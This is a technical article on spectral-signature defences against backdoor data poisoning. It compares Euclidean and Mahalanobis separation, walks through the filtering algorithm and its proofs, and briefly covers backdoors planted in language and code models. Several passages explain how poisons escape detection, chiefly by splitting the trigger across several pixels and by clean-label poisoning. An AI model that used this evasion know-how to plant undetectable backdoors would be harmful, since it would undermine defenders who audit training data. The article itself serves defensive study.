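# Mahalanobis and Euclidean separation as conditions for detecting poisoned representations

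## What does the defender see, and what do the two distances measure?

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker adds examples containing a trigger to the training data and gives them a label of the attacker's choice, the target label. The trigger can be as small as one discoloured pixel in a photograph. A network trained on this data classifies ordinary inputs correctly but assigns the target label to most inputs that contain the trigger, so a normal accuracy test does not reveal the attack. One large family of defences searches for the poisoned examples in the trained network's activations, on the assumption that they form a small group separate from the clean examples with the same label.

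Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, while Mahalanobis distance scales that length by how much the clean examples vary in that direction. The two can differ by a factor of ten on the same data, and a detection method that relies on one can miss a poisoned group that is obvious under the other.

### The attacker and the defender

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give the attacker and the user roles that later work has largely kept. The attacker can see and alter the training data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but the user trains the network, using data from outside. In one of their attacks, the attacker adds a grey pixel near the corner of a photograph of a plane, where it could pass for cloud, and labels the image "bird". They tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images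 with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images added, the network kept its usual accuracy of 92–93% on clean test images but put close to 90% of the triggered ones under the target label. A similar one-pixel attack in *SPECTRE*, by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), used only 125 poisoned images and still succeeded on 63% of triggered test images.

Those 250 images make up about half a percent of the whole training set, but a much larger share of the examples a defender sees when examining only the target label. The relevant measure is therefore the poison share, ε, the fraction of examples with the target label that are poisoned. Here that is 250 out of 5,250, or 4.8%. (Hayase and colleagues divide by the clean examples only, which gives 5% for the same attack.) Language models are vulnerable too. In a joint study, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing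 Institute and Anthropic planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents, whatever the size of the model, as Tangermann reported in *Researchers Find It's Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind*.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes examples from other classes, such as planes, adds the trigger and changes the label to the target class, such as "bird". In a clean-label attack, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) defines it, the attacker poisons only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Clean-label poisons are harder to spot by eye. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a hateful tweet labelled "no hate speech", which any reader would query, whereas a harmless tweet with that label raises no suspicion. Clean-label attacks are also harder to carry out,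 because the content already explains the label and the network can rely less on the trigger. Mislabelled planes can differ from the birds around them both by having the trigger and by being planes, while clean-label poisons differ only by the trigger and whatever else the attacker did to the image.

The defender holds the full training set and controls training. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender does not know whether any data are poisoned, how much is poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which label is the target. It also assumes that the defender has a small set of trusted clean examples, 30 per class by default, whereas Hayase and colleagues assume none. This difference matters because computing Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how clean data vary, and a defender without trusted examples has to estimate this from data that may contain poison.

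### From examples to points

The defender trains a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned examples, then runs each example x through the trained network and records the activations at one chosen layer. These activations are the example's representation, h = φ(x), where φ is the network up to that layer. If the layer has d activations, each representation is a point in d-dimensional space. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, d is 4,096.

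Tran and colleagues tried searching for poisoned examples among the raw images, but the signal was too weak. They argue that training tends to amplify the trigger because it predicts the target label very well by itself, so the triggered examples have moved away from the rest by the later layers. They used the second-to-last residual unit (one of the repeated blocks of their network) because their method removed the most poison there on average.

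So the target class should contain two populations, a large clean one and a small poisoned one. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) shows such a case in a plot of last-layer activations, where poisoned and legitimate examples fall into two distinct clusters. But the same paper notes that a standard clustering algorithm set to find two groups will return two whether or not there is any poison. Clean classes also vary internally, as when a bird class includes birds in flight and birds on branches. Yang and colleagues identify this kind of legitimate variation as the persistent difficulty in the field, since it can both hide a poisoned group and look like one. A defender therefore needs a description of the class's ordinary spread to judge a gap against.

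### Spread, and the direction of most spread

Take the n examples that carry one label, with representations h₁, …, hₙ.

- The mean, μ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n, is the centre of the cloud of points. Subtracting it from every representation centres the data.
- The covariance matrix, C, is the average of (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all n examples. It is a d × d table that records how much each activation varies and how each pair of activations varies together.
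- The variance along a direction is uᵀCu, where u is a vector of length 1. It is the average squared distance from the mean, counting only movement along u. Its square root is the standard deviation along u.
- The top singular vector, v, is the u for which uᵀCu is largest. It is the direction in which the cloud is longest.

The leading eigenvector v of C is called a "singular vector" because it can also be found by stacking the centred representations as the rows of a matrix and taking that matrix's singular value decomposition. Tran and colleagues score each example by its squared projection on this vector, ((hᵢ − μ)·v)², and remove the examples with the highest scores.

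C describes clean and poisoned examples together, because the defender has only the mixed data. The clean covariance, Σ, is the same matrix computed from the clean examples alone. Computing Σ directly requires knowing which examples are clean, so in practice the defender has to estimate it. SPECTRE, the defence of Hayase and colleagues, attempts to do this from contaminated data. The definitions below assume that Σ is known.

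### Two ways to measure the same shift

Let Δ be the mean shift: the mean of the poisoned representations minus the mean of the clean ones in the same class. Its Euclidean length is

‖Δ‖ = √(ΔᵀΔ),

the distance a ruler would give. A step of 6 counts as 6 in every direction.

The Mahalanobis separation is

ρ = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ),

the size of the shift in units of the clean spread. In one dimension this is just the shift divided by the clean standard deviation. In several dimensions, choose axes along the eigenvectors of Σ (its principal axes), and write δ₁, …, δ_d for the parts of the shift along them and s₁, …, s_d for the clean standard deviations. Then

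ρ² = (δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δ_d/s_d)².

Each part of the shift counts in proportion to how unusual it would be for a clean example.

Orlov's encyclopedia article *Mahalanobis distance* traces the measure to papers that P. Mahalanobis published in 1930 and 1936, where it served as a distance between two normal distributions with the same covariance. When two such distributions are a distance ρ apart, the best flat boundary lies halfway between them, and the share of each that falls on its own side is Φ(ρ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That share is 99.9% at ρ = 6 but 62% at ρ = 0.6, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Real poisons may not be normally distributed or have the same covariance as the clean examples, so these percentages give only a rough sense of scale.

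### Whitening turns one distance into the other

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the data variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write it as z = Wh, where the matrix W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The usual choice here is the inverse square root, W = Σ^(−1/2), which they call Mahalanobis whitening. It rotates the data so that the eigenvectors of Σ line up with the axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back, which makes a long, thin cloud of clean points round.

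The link between the distances takes one line. After whitening, the shift is Σ^(−1/2)Δ, and its squared Euclidean length is

‖Σ^(−1/2)Δ‖² = ΔᵀΣ^(−1/2)Σ^(−1/2)Δ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = ρ².

Mahalanobis distance is therefore Euclidean distance in whitened data. Every whitening matrix gives the same distance. There are infinitely many such matrices, as Kessy and colleagues show, but they differ only by a final rotation or reflection, which does not change lengths. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), for instance, proves the same equivalence using a triangular factor of Σ instead of the square root.

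A second property follows from the formula. Suppose someone applies an invertible matrix A to every representation, stretching, shearing or rotating the axes. The shift becomes AΔ and the clean covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so

(AΔ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(AΔ) = ΔᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹AΔ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

and ρ has not moved. Euclidean distance survives only rotations and reflections, as course notes from Princeton University put it. This is more than tidiness when the data are activations, whose scale is partly arbitrary. In a network with rectified linear units (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero), one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, and the network computes exactly the same outputs. Any Euclidean shift along that unit is now ten times as long. The Mahalanobis separation is the same as before.

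### Three cases

A two-dimensional example shows how the two distances can differ. The clean representations have their mean at the origin, with standard deviation 10 along a horizontal "noisy" axis and 1 along a vertical "quiet" axis. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The poison share is 5%. The poisons have the same covariance around their own mean, and only that mean changes from case to case.

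| Case | Mean of the poisons (noisy, quiet) | Euclidean distance ‖Δ‖ | Mahalanobis separation ρ | Position after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | (0, 6) |
| B | (6, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| C | (60, 0) | 60 | 6 | (6, 0) |

A and B are the same length and differ tenfold in ρ. A and C have the same ρ and differ tenfold in length.

All three shifts lie along an axis, so ρ is the length of the shift divided by the clean standard deviation along that axis. For a slanted shift, the same calculation underestimates ρ. Suppose the poisons sit at (6, 3). The shift is 6.7 long and the clean standard deviation along its direction is about 9.0, which gives a ratio of 0.75. The true value of ρ is √(0.6² + 3²), or about 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from the 3 units on the quiet axis. A shift can therefore lie mostly along the noisy axis and still separate the poisons well if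 its component on the quiet axis is large enough.

### What whitening can and cannot help with

The claim that whitening recovers poisons buried in noise is true in one sense and false in another, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

In case A the shift lies along the quiet axis and is six clean standard deviations long, so the poisons would stand out if we looked only at that axis. But clean examples spread ten times as widely along the other axis, which dominates any search for the direction of most variation. Whitening shrinks the standard deviation along that noisy axis from 10 to 1 and leaves the shift at 6. Hayase and colleagues write that whitening amplifies the signature of the poison, and it does so by shrinking the competing directions relative to the signature.

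In case B the noise lies along the shift. Whitening shrinks both by a factor of ten, so the shift falls from 6 to 0.6 and the poisons overlap with the clean examples exactly as much as before. No linear rescaling could reduce the overlap, since ρ is the same in all coordinates.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a simplified classifier on poisoned data and measures the strength of a trigger by T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is now the unit vector in the trigger's direction in input space. T is large when the trigger points along directions in which the data vary little. With the Σ of the example above, T is 0.1 for a trigger along the noisy axis and 1 for a trigger along the quiet axis. The paper mistakenly describes T as "large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary". Its theorems use the formula, so this error does not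 affect the results, but a reader who relied on the description would expect whitening to help in case B and not in case A.

Case C also lies along the noisy axis, and its poisons are well separated because the shift is large, 60 units against a standard deviation of 10. Whitening does not contribute to this separation.

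## When does the top singular vector find the poison?

Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method scores unwhitened representations along their top singular vector. It works when the poisons are the reason the class varies so much in that direction. If the clean examples vary more in some other direction, the method ranks all the examples by ordinary differences among the clean ones, and the poisons can land anywhere in the ranking.

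### The algorithm

The defender needs the training set, an untrained network and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole training set.
2. Pick a label and record the representation of every example that has it.
3. Subtract the mean of these representations from each one.
4. Compute the top singular vector v of the centred representations.
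5. Give each example its spectral score, ((h − μ)·v)².
6. Discard the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from fresh random weights on the remaining data.

The score is squared because the sign of v is arbitrary, so the poisons' projections onto v may be positive or negative. The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that score higher than some of the poisons.

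Since the defender does not know the target label, they must remove examples from every class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, they remove 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, but the retrained networks were about as accurate on clean test images as before. Choosing the limit is harder, because a real defender is unlikely to know the poison share, as Le, Le-Cong and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). They applied the method to models of program code and discarded a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead.

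### What a shifted group does to the covariance

The vector v depends on C, the covariance matrix of the whole class, so we next work out what the poisons contribute to C.

The poisons pull the class mean a fraction ε of the way towards themselves. Seen from that mean, the centre of the clean examples lies at −εΔ and the centre of the poisons at (1−ε)Δ. When we measure a group's spread from a point other than its own mean, we get the group's own covariance plus a term for the gap. The clean examples therefore contribute Σ + ε²ΔΔᵀ. The poisons contribute Σ_p + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ, where Σ_p is their covariance around their own mean. Weighting each group by its share gives

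C = (1−ε)Σ + εΣ_p + [(1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)²]ΔΔᵀ,

and since the bracket simplifies to ε(1−ε),

C = (1−ε)Σ + εΣ_p + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The mean shift contributes only the last term. Along a unit vector u, this term adds variance ε(1−ε)(u·Δ)². The added variance is largest along the shift, where it equals ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², and is zero in directions perpendicular to the shift. At a poison share of 5%, ε(1−ε) is 0.0475.

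The same term appears in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a survey of the field from which Tran and colleagues took their method. The survey's explanation is that if a share ε of the points moves the average by δ in some direction, those points must lie about δ/ε away in that direction, so they add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. A small group that moves the average far therefore also noticeably increases the variance.

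That argument works for estimating a mean, where outliers can stay if they hardly move it. A backdoor defender still needs to remove such outliers, because the network can learn the trigger from them. In case A, for example, the poisons are shifted 6 units along the quiet axis but move the class mean by only 0.3.

The formula also holds for two clean groups within a class. Suppose a class is half cats and half dogs. The split adds variance equal to ½ × ½ = 0.25 times the squared distance between the cat mean and the dog mean, whereas a 5% poison group adds only 0.0475 times the squared distance between the poison mean and the clean mean. To add as much variance as the cat–dog split, the poison mean has to be about 2.3 times as far from the clean mean as the cat mean is from the dog mean, or about five times as far if the poison share is 1%.

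Tran and colleagues tested a version of this by merging cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and planting triggered cars among them. Their method still removed every poisoned car. That is encouraging, but a network that no longer has to tell cats from dogs may place them closer together.

### Alignment and overlap

The method works only if v points along the shift (alignment) and the clean and poisoned examples score differently along v (low overlap). The shift must be large relative to a different quantity in each condition, although people often describe both as "the shift must be large".

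Alignment is easiest to see when the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples and the shift lies along one of the principal axes of Σ. Call the clean variance along that axis s², and call the largest clean variance along any other axis λ. The shift raises the variance on its own axis and leaves the others alone, so v points along the shift when

s² + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > λ, or equivalently ‖Δ‖² > (λ − s²) / (ε(1−ε)).

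The comparison is with the noisiest direction anywhere in the clean data, even one that has nothing to do with the trigger.

The overlap between clean and poisoned scores depends only on the representations' components along v. Along v, the two centres are |v·Δ| apart and the clean standard deviation is √(vᵀΣv). If the gap is small compared with that standard deviation, the scores overlap.

Clean variance along the shift therefore makes alignment easier, because s² counts towards the total that must exceed λ, but it makes overlap worse. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) treats the two requirements separately in its proof for whitened data. One lemma bounds the angle between v and the shift, and another bounds how many poisons pass the filter for a given angle and shift.

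### The three cases without whitening

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the clean variances are 100 on the noisy axis and 1 on the quiet axis, and the poison share is 5%. The method removes the top 7.5% of the class. The removal rates below assume that both groups follow normal distributions.

| Case | Shift (noisy, quiet) | Class variance, noisy axis | Class variance, quiet axis | Shift along v, in clean standard deviations | Share of poisons removed |
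|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 6) | 100 | 2.71 | 0 | 7.5% |
| B | (6, 0) | 101.71 | 1 | 0.6 | about 12% |
| C | (60, 0) | 271 | 1 | 6 | nearly all |

In case A, the shift adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along the quiet axis, bringing it to 2.71, far below the noisy axis's 100. So v is the noisy axis, along which the poisons have the same distribution as the clean examples. The filter therefore removes about 7.5% of the poisons, as it would if it picked examples at random.

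v turns towards the poisons only when 0.0475‖Δ‖² exceeds 99, which requires the shift to grow from 6 to about 46. At a poison share of 1%, the shift has to reach 100. With a shift of 6, no poison share is large enough to turn v, because ε(1−ε) never exceeds 0.25 and the variance on the quiet axis therefore never exceeds 10. Once the shift passes 46, the poisons are 46 clean standard deviations out and the filter removes all of them, so a very small increase in the shift takes detection from chance level to near perfection.

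*Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, Li and Yao, 2026) treats this turn as a nuisance. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by the directions of greatest variance, and its first component is the top singular vector. Statisticians usually want that component to describe the clean data, whereas a backdoor defender wants it to turn toward the poison. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a shifted group of 15% of the points turns the first component almost at right angles to the clean one.

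In case B, the vector points exactly along the shift, but the method still fails because the poisoned and clean examples overlap in that direction. The filter removes about 12% of the poisons and 7% of the clean examples, which lowers the poison share from 5% to about 4.8%.

Case C meets both requirements. The shift adds 171 to the variance of the noisy axis, and the poisons lie six clean standard deviations out along that axis. The filter removes nearly all of them, along with about 2.6% of the clean examples.

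The top singular vector is the noisy axis in all three cases, so the defender cannot tell from the vector alone which case applies. The largest variance differs (100, 102 or 271), but the defender can interpret it only if they know what it would have been without poison.

Detection can also fail when the shift has components along both axes. With the earlier shift of (6, 3), whose Mahalanobis separation is 3.1, v stays within half a degree of the noisy axis, and the poisons are shifted along v by only 0.6 clean standard deviations. The score leaves out the shift along the quiet axis, which would have identified them.

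A misaligned filter can also make the poisoning worse. In case A, the poisons spread as widely along the noisy axis as the clean examples do, so the filter removes the same proportion of each. Wang and colleagues construct an example where the clean data vary widely in every direction but one, and all the poisons sit at a single point along that direction. Projected onto v, the poisons land near the middle of the clean examples and get some of the lowest scores in the class. The filter then removes only clean data, and with the numbers used here the poison share would rise from 5% to 5.4%. Hayase and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network, where the attack success rate with 125 poisoned images rose from 63% to 83% after filtering and retraining.

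### A sufficient condition

Tran and colleagues define success as follows. The clean and poisoned groups are ε-spectrally separable if there is some distance t for which

- fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the class mean along v, and
- fewer than a share ε of the poisons lie nearer than t.

At ε = 5%, fewer than one in twenty of either group is on the wrong side of t.

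The paper describes removing the top ε share of a separable class as essentially guaranteed to remove all the poison, which is slightly too strong. The definition of separability does not determine how examples scoring above t are ranked. At ε = 5%, clean examples making up almost 4.75% of the class could score above t, and in the worst case all of them would outscore every poison. Removing the top 7.5% (1.5ε) would then remove only about 55% of the poisons. Removing the top 10% (2ε) would remove every example above t, including more than 95% of the poisons. Real poisons may well score higher than the clean examples above t, but that is an additional assumption.

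Lemma 3.1 gives a condition under which the groups are separable. Let σ² be a number that the variance of neither group exceeds in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the clean and poisoned groups are ε-spectrally separable. Taking square roots, the shift must be at least σ√(6/ε), which is about 11σ at a poison share of 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. The condition is Euclidean: it sets the plain length of the shift against the largest variance anywhere.

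The proof deals with alignment and then with overlap. Write g = |v·Δ| for the distance between the two centres along v.

*Alignment (Lemma 3.3).* Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least the variance along the shift, which is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². By the mixture formula, the variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1−ε)g². Putting the two together,

g² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

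The lemma's assumption implies that σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this gives g² ≥ (1 − 1/(6(1−ε)))‖Δ‖². For ε below one half, this is at least ⅔‖Δ‖², and so at least 4σ²/ε. The centres are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

*Overlap (Lemma 3.2).* For any distribution with finite variance, at most a share 1/k² of the values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean (Chebyshev's inequality). Taking k = 1/√ε shows that all but at most a share ε of each group lies within σ/√ε of its own centre. The two intervals containing these values do not overlap once their centres are 2σ/√ε apart, which is the separation obtained in the alignment step.

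The published version has two slips in the constants. Lemma 3.3 gives only g² ≥ 2σ²/ε, but its derivation yields g² ≥ 4σ²/ε, and the overlap step requires the factor of 4. With a factor of 2, the bound on missed poisons would be about 5.8ε instead of ε.

The proof's other slip is to omit a factor of 1−2ε. The score measures distance from the class mean, which lies εg from the clean centre, and ignores direction, so the usable gap is (1−2ε)g rather than g. At ε = 5% the argument still holds, but barely, while at 10% the constant would have to be about 7.4 instead of 6. Near ε = ½ the lemma cannot hold, because the two groups lie almost equally far from the class mean and can have identical scores. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", and none of this matters much for small poison shares. They also prove a finite-sample version with 10 in place of 6, which raises the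 required shift at 5% to about 14σ.

### Why rare poisons have to lie so far out

Both halves of the proof contribute to the factor 1/ε, for different reasons. In the alignment step, poisons that make up a share ε of the class add only about ε‖Δ‖² to the variance, so their squared shift must be on the order of σ²/ε to stand out against a clean variance of σ². In the overlap step, the defender can accept only about as many false alarms as there are poisons, so the cutoff must be further out when poisons are rarer. Chebyshev's inequality puts it at σ/√ε, which is 4.5σ at a poison share of 5% and 10σ at 1%.

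Chebyshev's inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution, so these cuts are pessimistic for most data. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie beyond 2 standard deviations and 1% beyond 2.6. Similarly, the robust-statistics survey gives the best achievable error for estimating a mean as order √ε when only the variance is bounded, but order ε√log(1/ε) when the tails are as light as a normal distribution's. Light tails therefore remove most of the extra separation that rare poisons need in the overlap step, but they don't make alignment easier, because the poisons still have to contribute enough variance to turn the vector.

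In Case C, the largest clean standard deviation is 10, so Lemma 3.1 requires a shift of about 110, yet the method works almost perfectly with a shift of 60. In Case A, it would also succeed with a shift of about 46 or more. Failing the lemma's condition is therefore weak evidence that the method will fail. A defender who knows the clean covariance learns more by checking alignment and overlap separately, but the clean covariance is usually unknown.

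Experiments show that detection depends on the number of poisoned examples. In the one-pixel attack of Hayase and colleagues, the method failed with between 64 and 256 poisoned images and succeeded with 512 or more. But a large share of poisoned data does not make up for a small shift. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), where the poisoned code had no explicit trigger, the best F1 score was 0.34, even with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

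### Looking along several vectors

If the poisons lie along the second or fifth singular vector, one remedy is to use several singular vectors. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) does this for program code. The top vector alone was not always enough, so the paper projects each example onto the top ten singular vectors and scores it by the length of the projection. Its explanation is that a trigger in code can be a complex structural change that shows up in many dimensions, whereas the image experiments used single pixels and small shapes.

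This idea has some theoretical support. Li and colleagues prove that, in high dimensions, a mean shift in a random direction leaves the leading clean components almost unchanged and, if it is strong enough, adds a component of its own. A long enough list of singular vectors should then include one for the poisons. However, a trained network may not put the trigger in a random direction, and the result does not specify how long the list must be.

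Le and colleagues tried seven lengths, from 1 to 50, with two sources of representations and two removal percentages. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one of these, 5% of the training data was poisoned, and the triggers were randomly generated dead code. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was still 100% under the usual settings, compared with 4% under the best ones. No single configuration was best in every scenario, so a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell in advance which one to use.

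Even a list of singular vectors that includes the right direction may not help, because the combined score still measures every direction in the same raw units. In Case A, two vectors cover the whole plane, including the quiet axis, so the score becomes the squared distance from the class mean. The poisons' position on the quiet axis adds about 32 to their scores, while the noisy axis adds 100 on average, and often much more, to every example's score, clean or poisoned. Removing the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores catches about 9% of the poisons, compared with 7.5% when the score used the noisy axis alone.

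## Do real poisons hide in low-variance directions?

In case A, the poisons lie far out along an axis on which clean examples barely vary, and the top singular vector points elsewhere. Experiments on small image classifiers suggest that real poisons are often similar, shifting along a direction in which clean examples vary less than they do along the noisiest one. Plain scoring (by the top singular vector, without whitening) then works only when there are enough poisons to turn the vector toward them. The most direct evidence comes from two papers, from 2018 and 2021, on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the evidence on newer and larger models is less direct.

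### Two attacks that plain scoring caught

Tran and colleagues recorded a class's singular values with and without poisons in two one-pixel attacks, one using planes labelled as birds and the other using cars labelled as cats. The planes raised the bird class's top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 and moved the class mean by 6.2. The cars raised the cat class's top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 and moved the class mean by 7.3.

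The paper does not report how long the shifts were, but these figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate also needs the number of poisons, which the paper does not state alongside the singular values. It does report that 250 poisons were too few to plant these two backdoors reliably and that 500 were enough, so this estimate assumes 500 poisons among 5,500 examples, or ε = 1/11. The class mean moves by εΔ, so the shift is eleven times as long as the movement of the mean. The variance along a singular vector of the centred data is its squared singular value divided by the number of examples.

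| | Birds + planes | Cats + cars |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift | 68 | 81 |
| Largest variance, clean examples only | 285 | 207 |
| Largest variance, poisons included | 473 | 645 |
| Variance added by the shift, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |
| Clean variance along the shift | at most 99 | at most 117 |
| Shift that Lemma 3.1 would require | 137 | 117 |

All the values in this table are reconstructions. The assumption of 500 poisons passes one check: with 250, the shift alone would add more variance than the mixed class has in any direction, which is impossible. (The paper's caption describes the numbers as singular values of the covariance matrix, but its text says they belong to the centred data, which fits their sizes better.)

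The limit on clean variance along the shift follows from the rows above it. In the bird class, no direction has a variance above 473, and the shift accounts for 384 of the variance along its own direction, which leaves at most 90 for the spread within the two groups. Clean examples make up ten elevenths of the class, so their variance along the shift is at most 99, about a third of their variance in the noisiest direction. In the cat class, the limit is a little over half of the clean variance in the noisiest direction. The planes therefore average at least 6.9 clean standard deviations from the clean mean along the shift, and the cars at least 7.5.

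So even in these two attacks, the poisons did not shift along the noisiest clean direction. Plain scoring could find them, even though both shifts were shorter than Lemma 3.1 requires, because the shift added more variance than the clean examples had in any direction: 384 against 285 for birds and 539 against 207 for cats.

The lower singular values support the same conclusion. With the planes included, the second value is 1,207, close to the first value without them, and the third is 1,130, close to the second value without them, 1,116. The cat class has the same pattern. The poisons seem to have added a new direction at the top and moved the old ones down a place, as they would if the shift were nearly perpendicular to the leading clean directions.

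This should become harder with fewer poisons. If 250 planes had the same shift of 68, they would add a variance of about 211. With the clean variance along the shift, the total would be at most 309, compared with 285 in the noisiest direction, so the vector could point along either the shift or the noisiest direction. With 125 planes, the total would be at most 209, and plain scoring would fail. This calculation ignores the possibility that a network trained on fewer poisons would also learn a shorter shift.

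Tran and colleagues' filter mostly did better than that with 250 poisons. In 13 of 18 attacks it missed at most one poison, and in the worst case, an attack with birds as the target, it missed 57. With 500 poisons it never missed more than seven.

### The same method on other attacks

In 2021, Hayase and colleagues got much worse results from the same method on the same kind of network. Their main attack labelled trucks as deer. With 500 one-pixel poisons, the plain filter removed 471, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0.4%. With 250 poisons, it removed 103, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time.

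Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of labels. Hayase and colleagues repeated the 500-poison attack on nine other pairs of source and target labels, and in six of them the attack success rate stayed above 35% after plain filtering. With ships as the source and frogs as the target, the filter removed 491 poisons and the backdoor disappeared. For deer and cars, it removed 283 and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. So plain scoring doesn't start to work at a fixed number of poisons, even for one trigger on one dataset. Hayase and colleagues trained only one poisoned network per setting, though, so some of the variation may be chance.

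They attribute the failures to misalignment, meaning that the direction that separates the poisons has much less variance than the top one. They illustrate this with an attack that used 250 poisons and two trigger pixels. The poisons are mixed in with the clean examples when plotted along the top two singular vectors, but they stand apart on the plane that best separates them, where the whole class has less variance. In another attack, with 500 poisons and three trigger pixels, the poisons remain mixed in on every pair of the top eight directions.

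The separating plane is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hayase and colleagues chose it knowing which examples were poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and only 5,250 examples, one can find directions that separate almost any group. SPECTRE provides stronger evidence. Without using labels for which examples were poisoned, it removed 237 of the same 250 poisons after robust whitening. The poisons were therefore separable, and plain scoring removed only nine because it used the wrong directions.

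The way detection fails also suggests misalignment. In one clean-label attack, Hayase and colleagues slightly altered images of deer to make them harder to classify and added a small pattern to the corners. Plain scoring removed all 250 poisons in one run but only one of 125 in another, although the attack with 125 still succeeded 84% of the time. If overlap were the main problem, halving the number of poisons should not make such a difference, because it does not by itself bring each poison closer to the clean examples. But it does halve the variance they add, and once that variance is too small, the vector no longer points in their direction at all.

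Some of the counts are lower than random removal would give. With three trigger pixels and 250 poisons, the plain filter discarded 375 of the 5,250 images in the class and caught no poisons, while random removal would have caught about 18. The poisons must therefore have been closer to the class mean along the top vector than many clean examples. Real networks can thus behave like Wang and colleagues' constructed example, in which a compact group of poisons gets some of the lowest scores.

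The number of poisons removed is a more reliable measure here than the attack success rate after retraining. With 125 poisons, the filter removed none in either the one-pixel or the three-pixel attack, yet the success rate rose by about 20 points in the one-pixel attack and fell from 62% to 35% in the three-pixel attack. Because the filter discarded only clean images, the poison share rose slightly in both, from 2.4% to 2.5%. Chance differences between training runs more likely explain most of the change in both success rates than damage from a misaligned filter does.

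### Splitting the trigger

An attacker who knows about plain scoring can make misalignment more likely by using several triggers. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisons into two or three groups, gave each group its own coloured pixel, and put all the pixels on the same image at test time. With 500 poisons split between three pixels, the attack succeeded 74% of the time when the test image had one pixel and 99% of the time when it had all three.

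To see why splitting helps the attacker, suppose that m triggers produce shifts of equal length L at right angles to each other, and that each trigger has an equal share of the poisons. Along any one of these shifts, the added variance is

(ε/m)(1 − ε/m)L².

This is the formula for a single trigger with ε/m in place of ε. Each group adds variance mainly in its own direction, so for small poison shares the variance added along each shift is roughly inversely proportional to the number of triggers. With a shift of 68 and 500 poisons, as in the bird attack, one trigger adds 384, two add about 201 in each direction and three add about 136. The largest clean variance in that class was 285. The poisons are as far from the clean examples as before, but too few lie along any one direction to pull the top vector toward it.

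Real shifts are unlikely to be at right angles. All the poisons in these attacks are trucks labelled as deer, so their shifts probably have a component in common, and splitting the trigger does not dilute that part. Even so, the pixel results fit the calculation fairly well:

| Trigger | Poisons | Removed by plain scoring | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after filtering and retraining |
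|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 94% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 89% | 88% |
| Two pixels, split | 500 | 172 | 99% | 91% |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 147 | 99% | 97% |
| One striped pattern | 500 | 19 | 98% | 98% |
| Two striped patterns, split | 500 | 176 | 100% | 100% |

Splitting 500 poisons between two pixels gives each pixel 250. The filter then removes about a third of the poisons, close to the 41% it removes when 250 poisons all use one pixel.

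The striped patterns do not fit the calculation. These triggers add a faint wave to the whole image, and a single one defeated plain scoring even with 500 poisons, so an attacker does not always need to split the trigger. Splitting it in two raised the number of poisons the filter removed from 19 to 176. The calculation does not explain this increase if the shifts stay the same length. The second pattern may have produced a longer shift than the first, or one of the two training runs may have been unusual.

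### Poisons that never show the trigger

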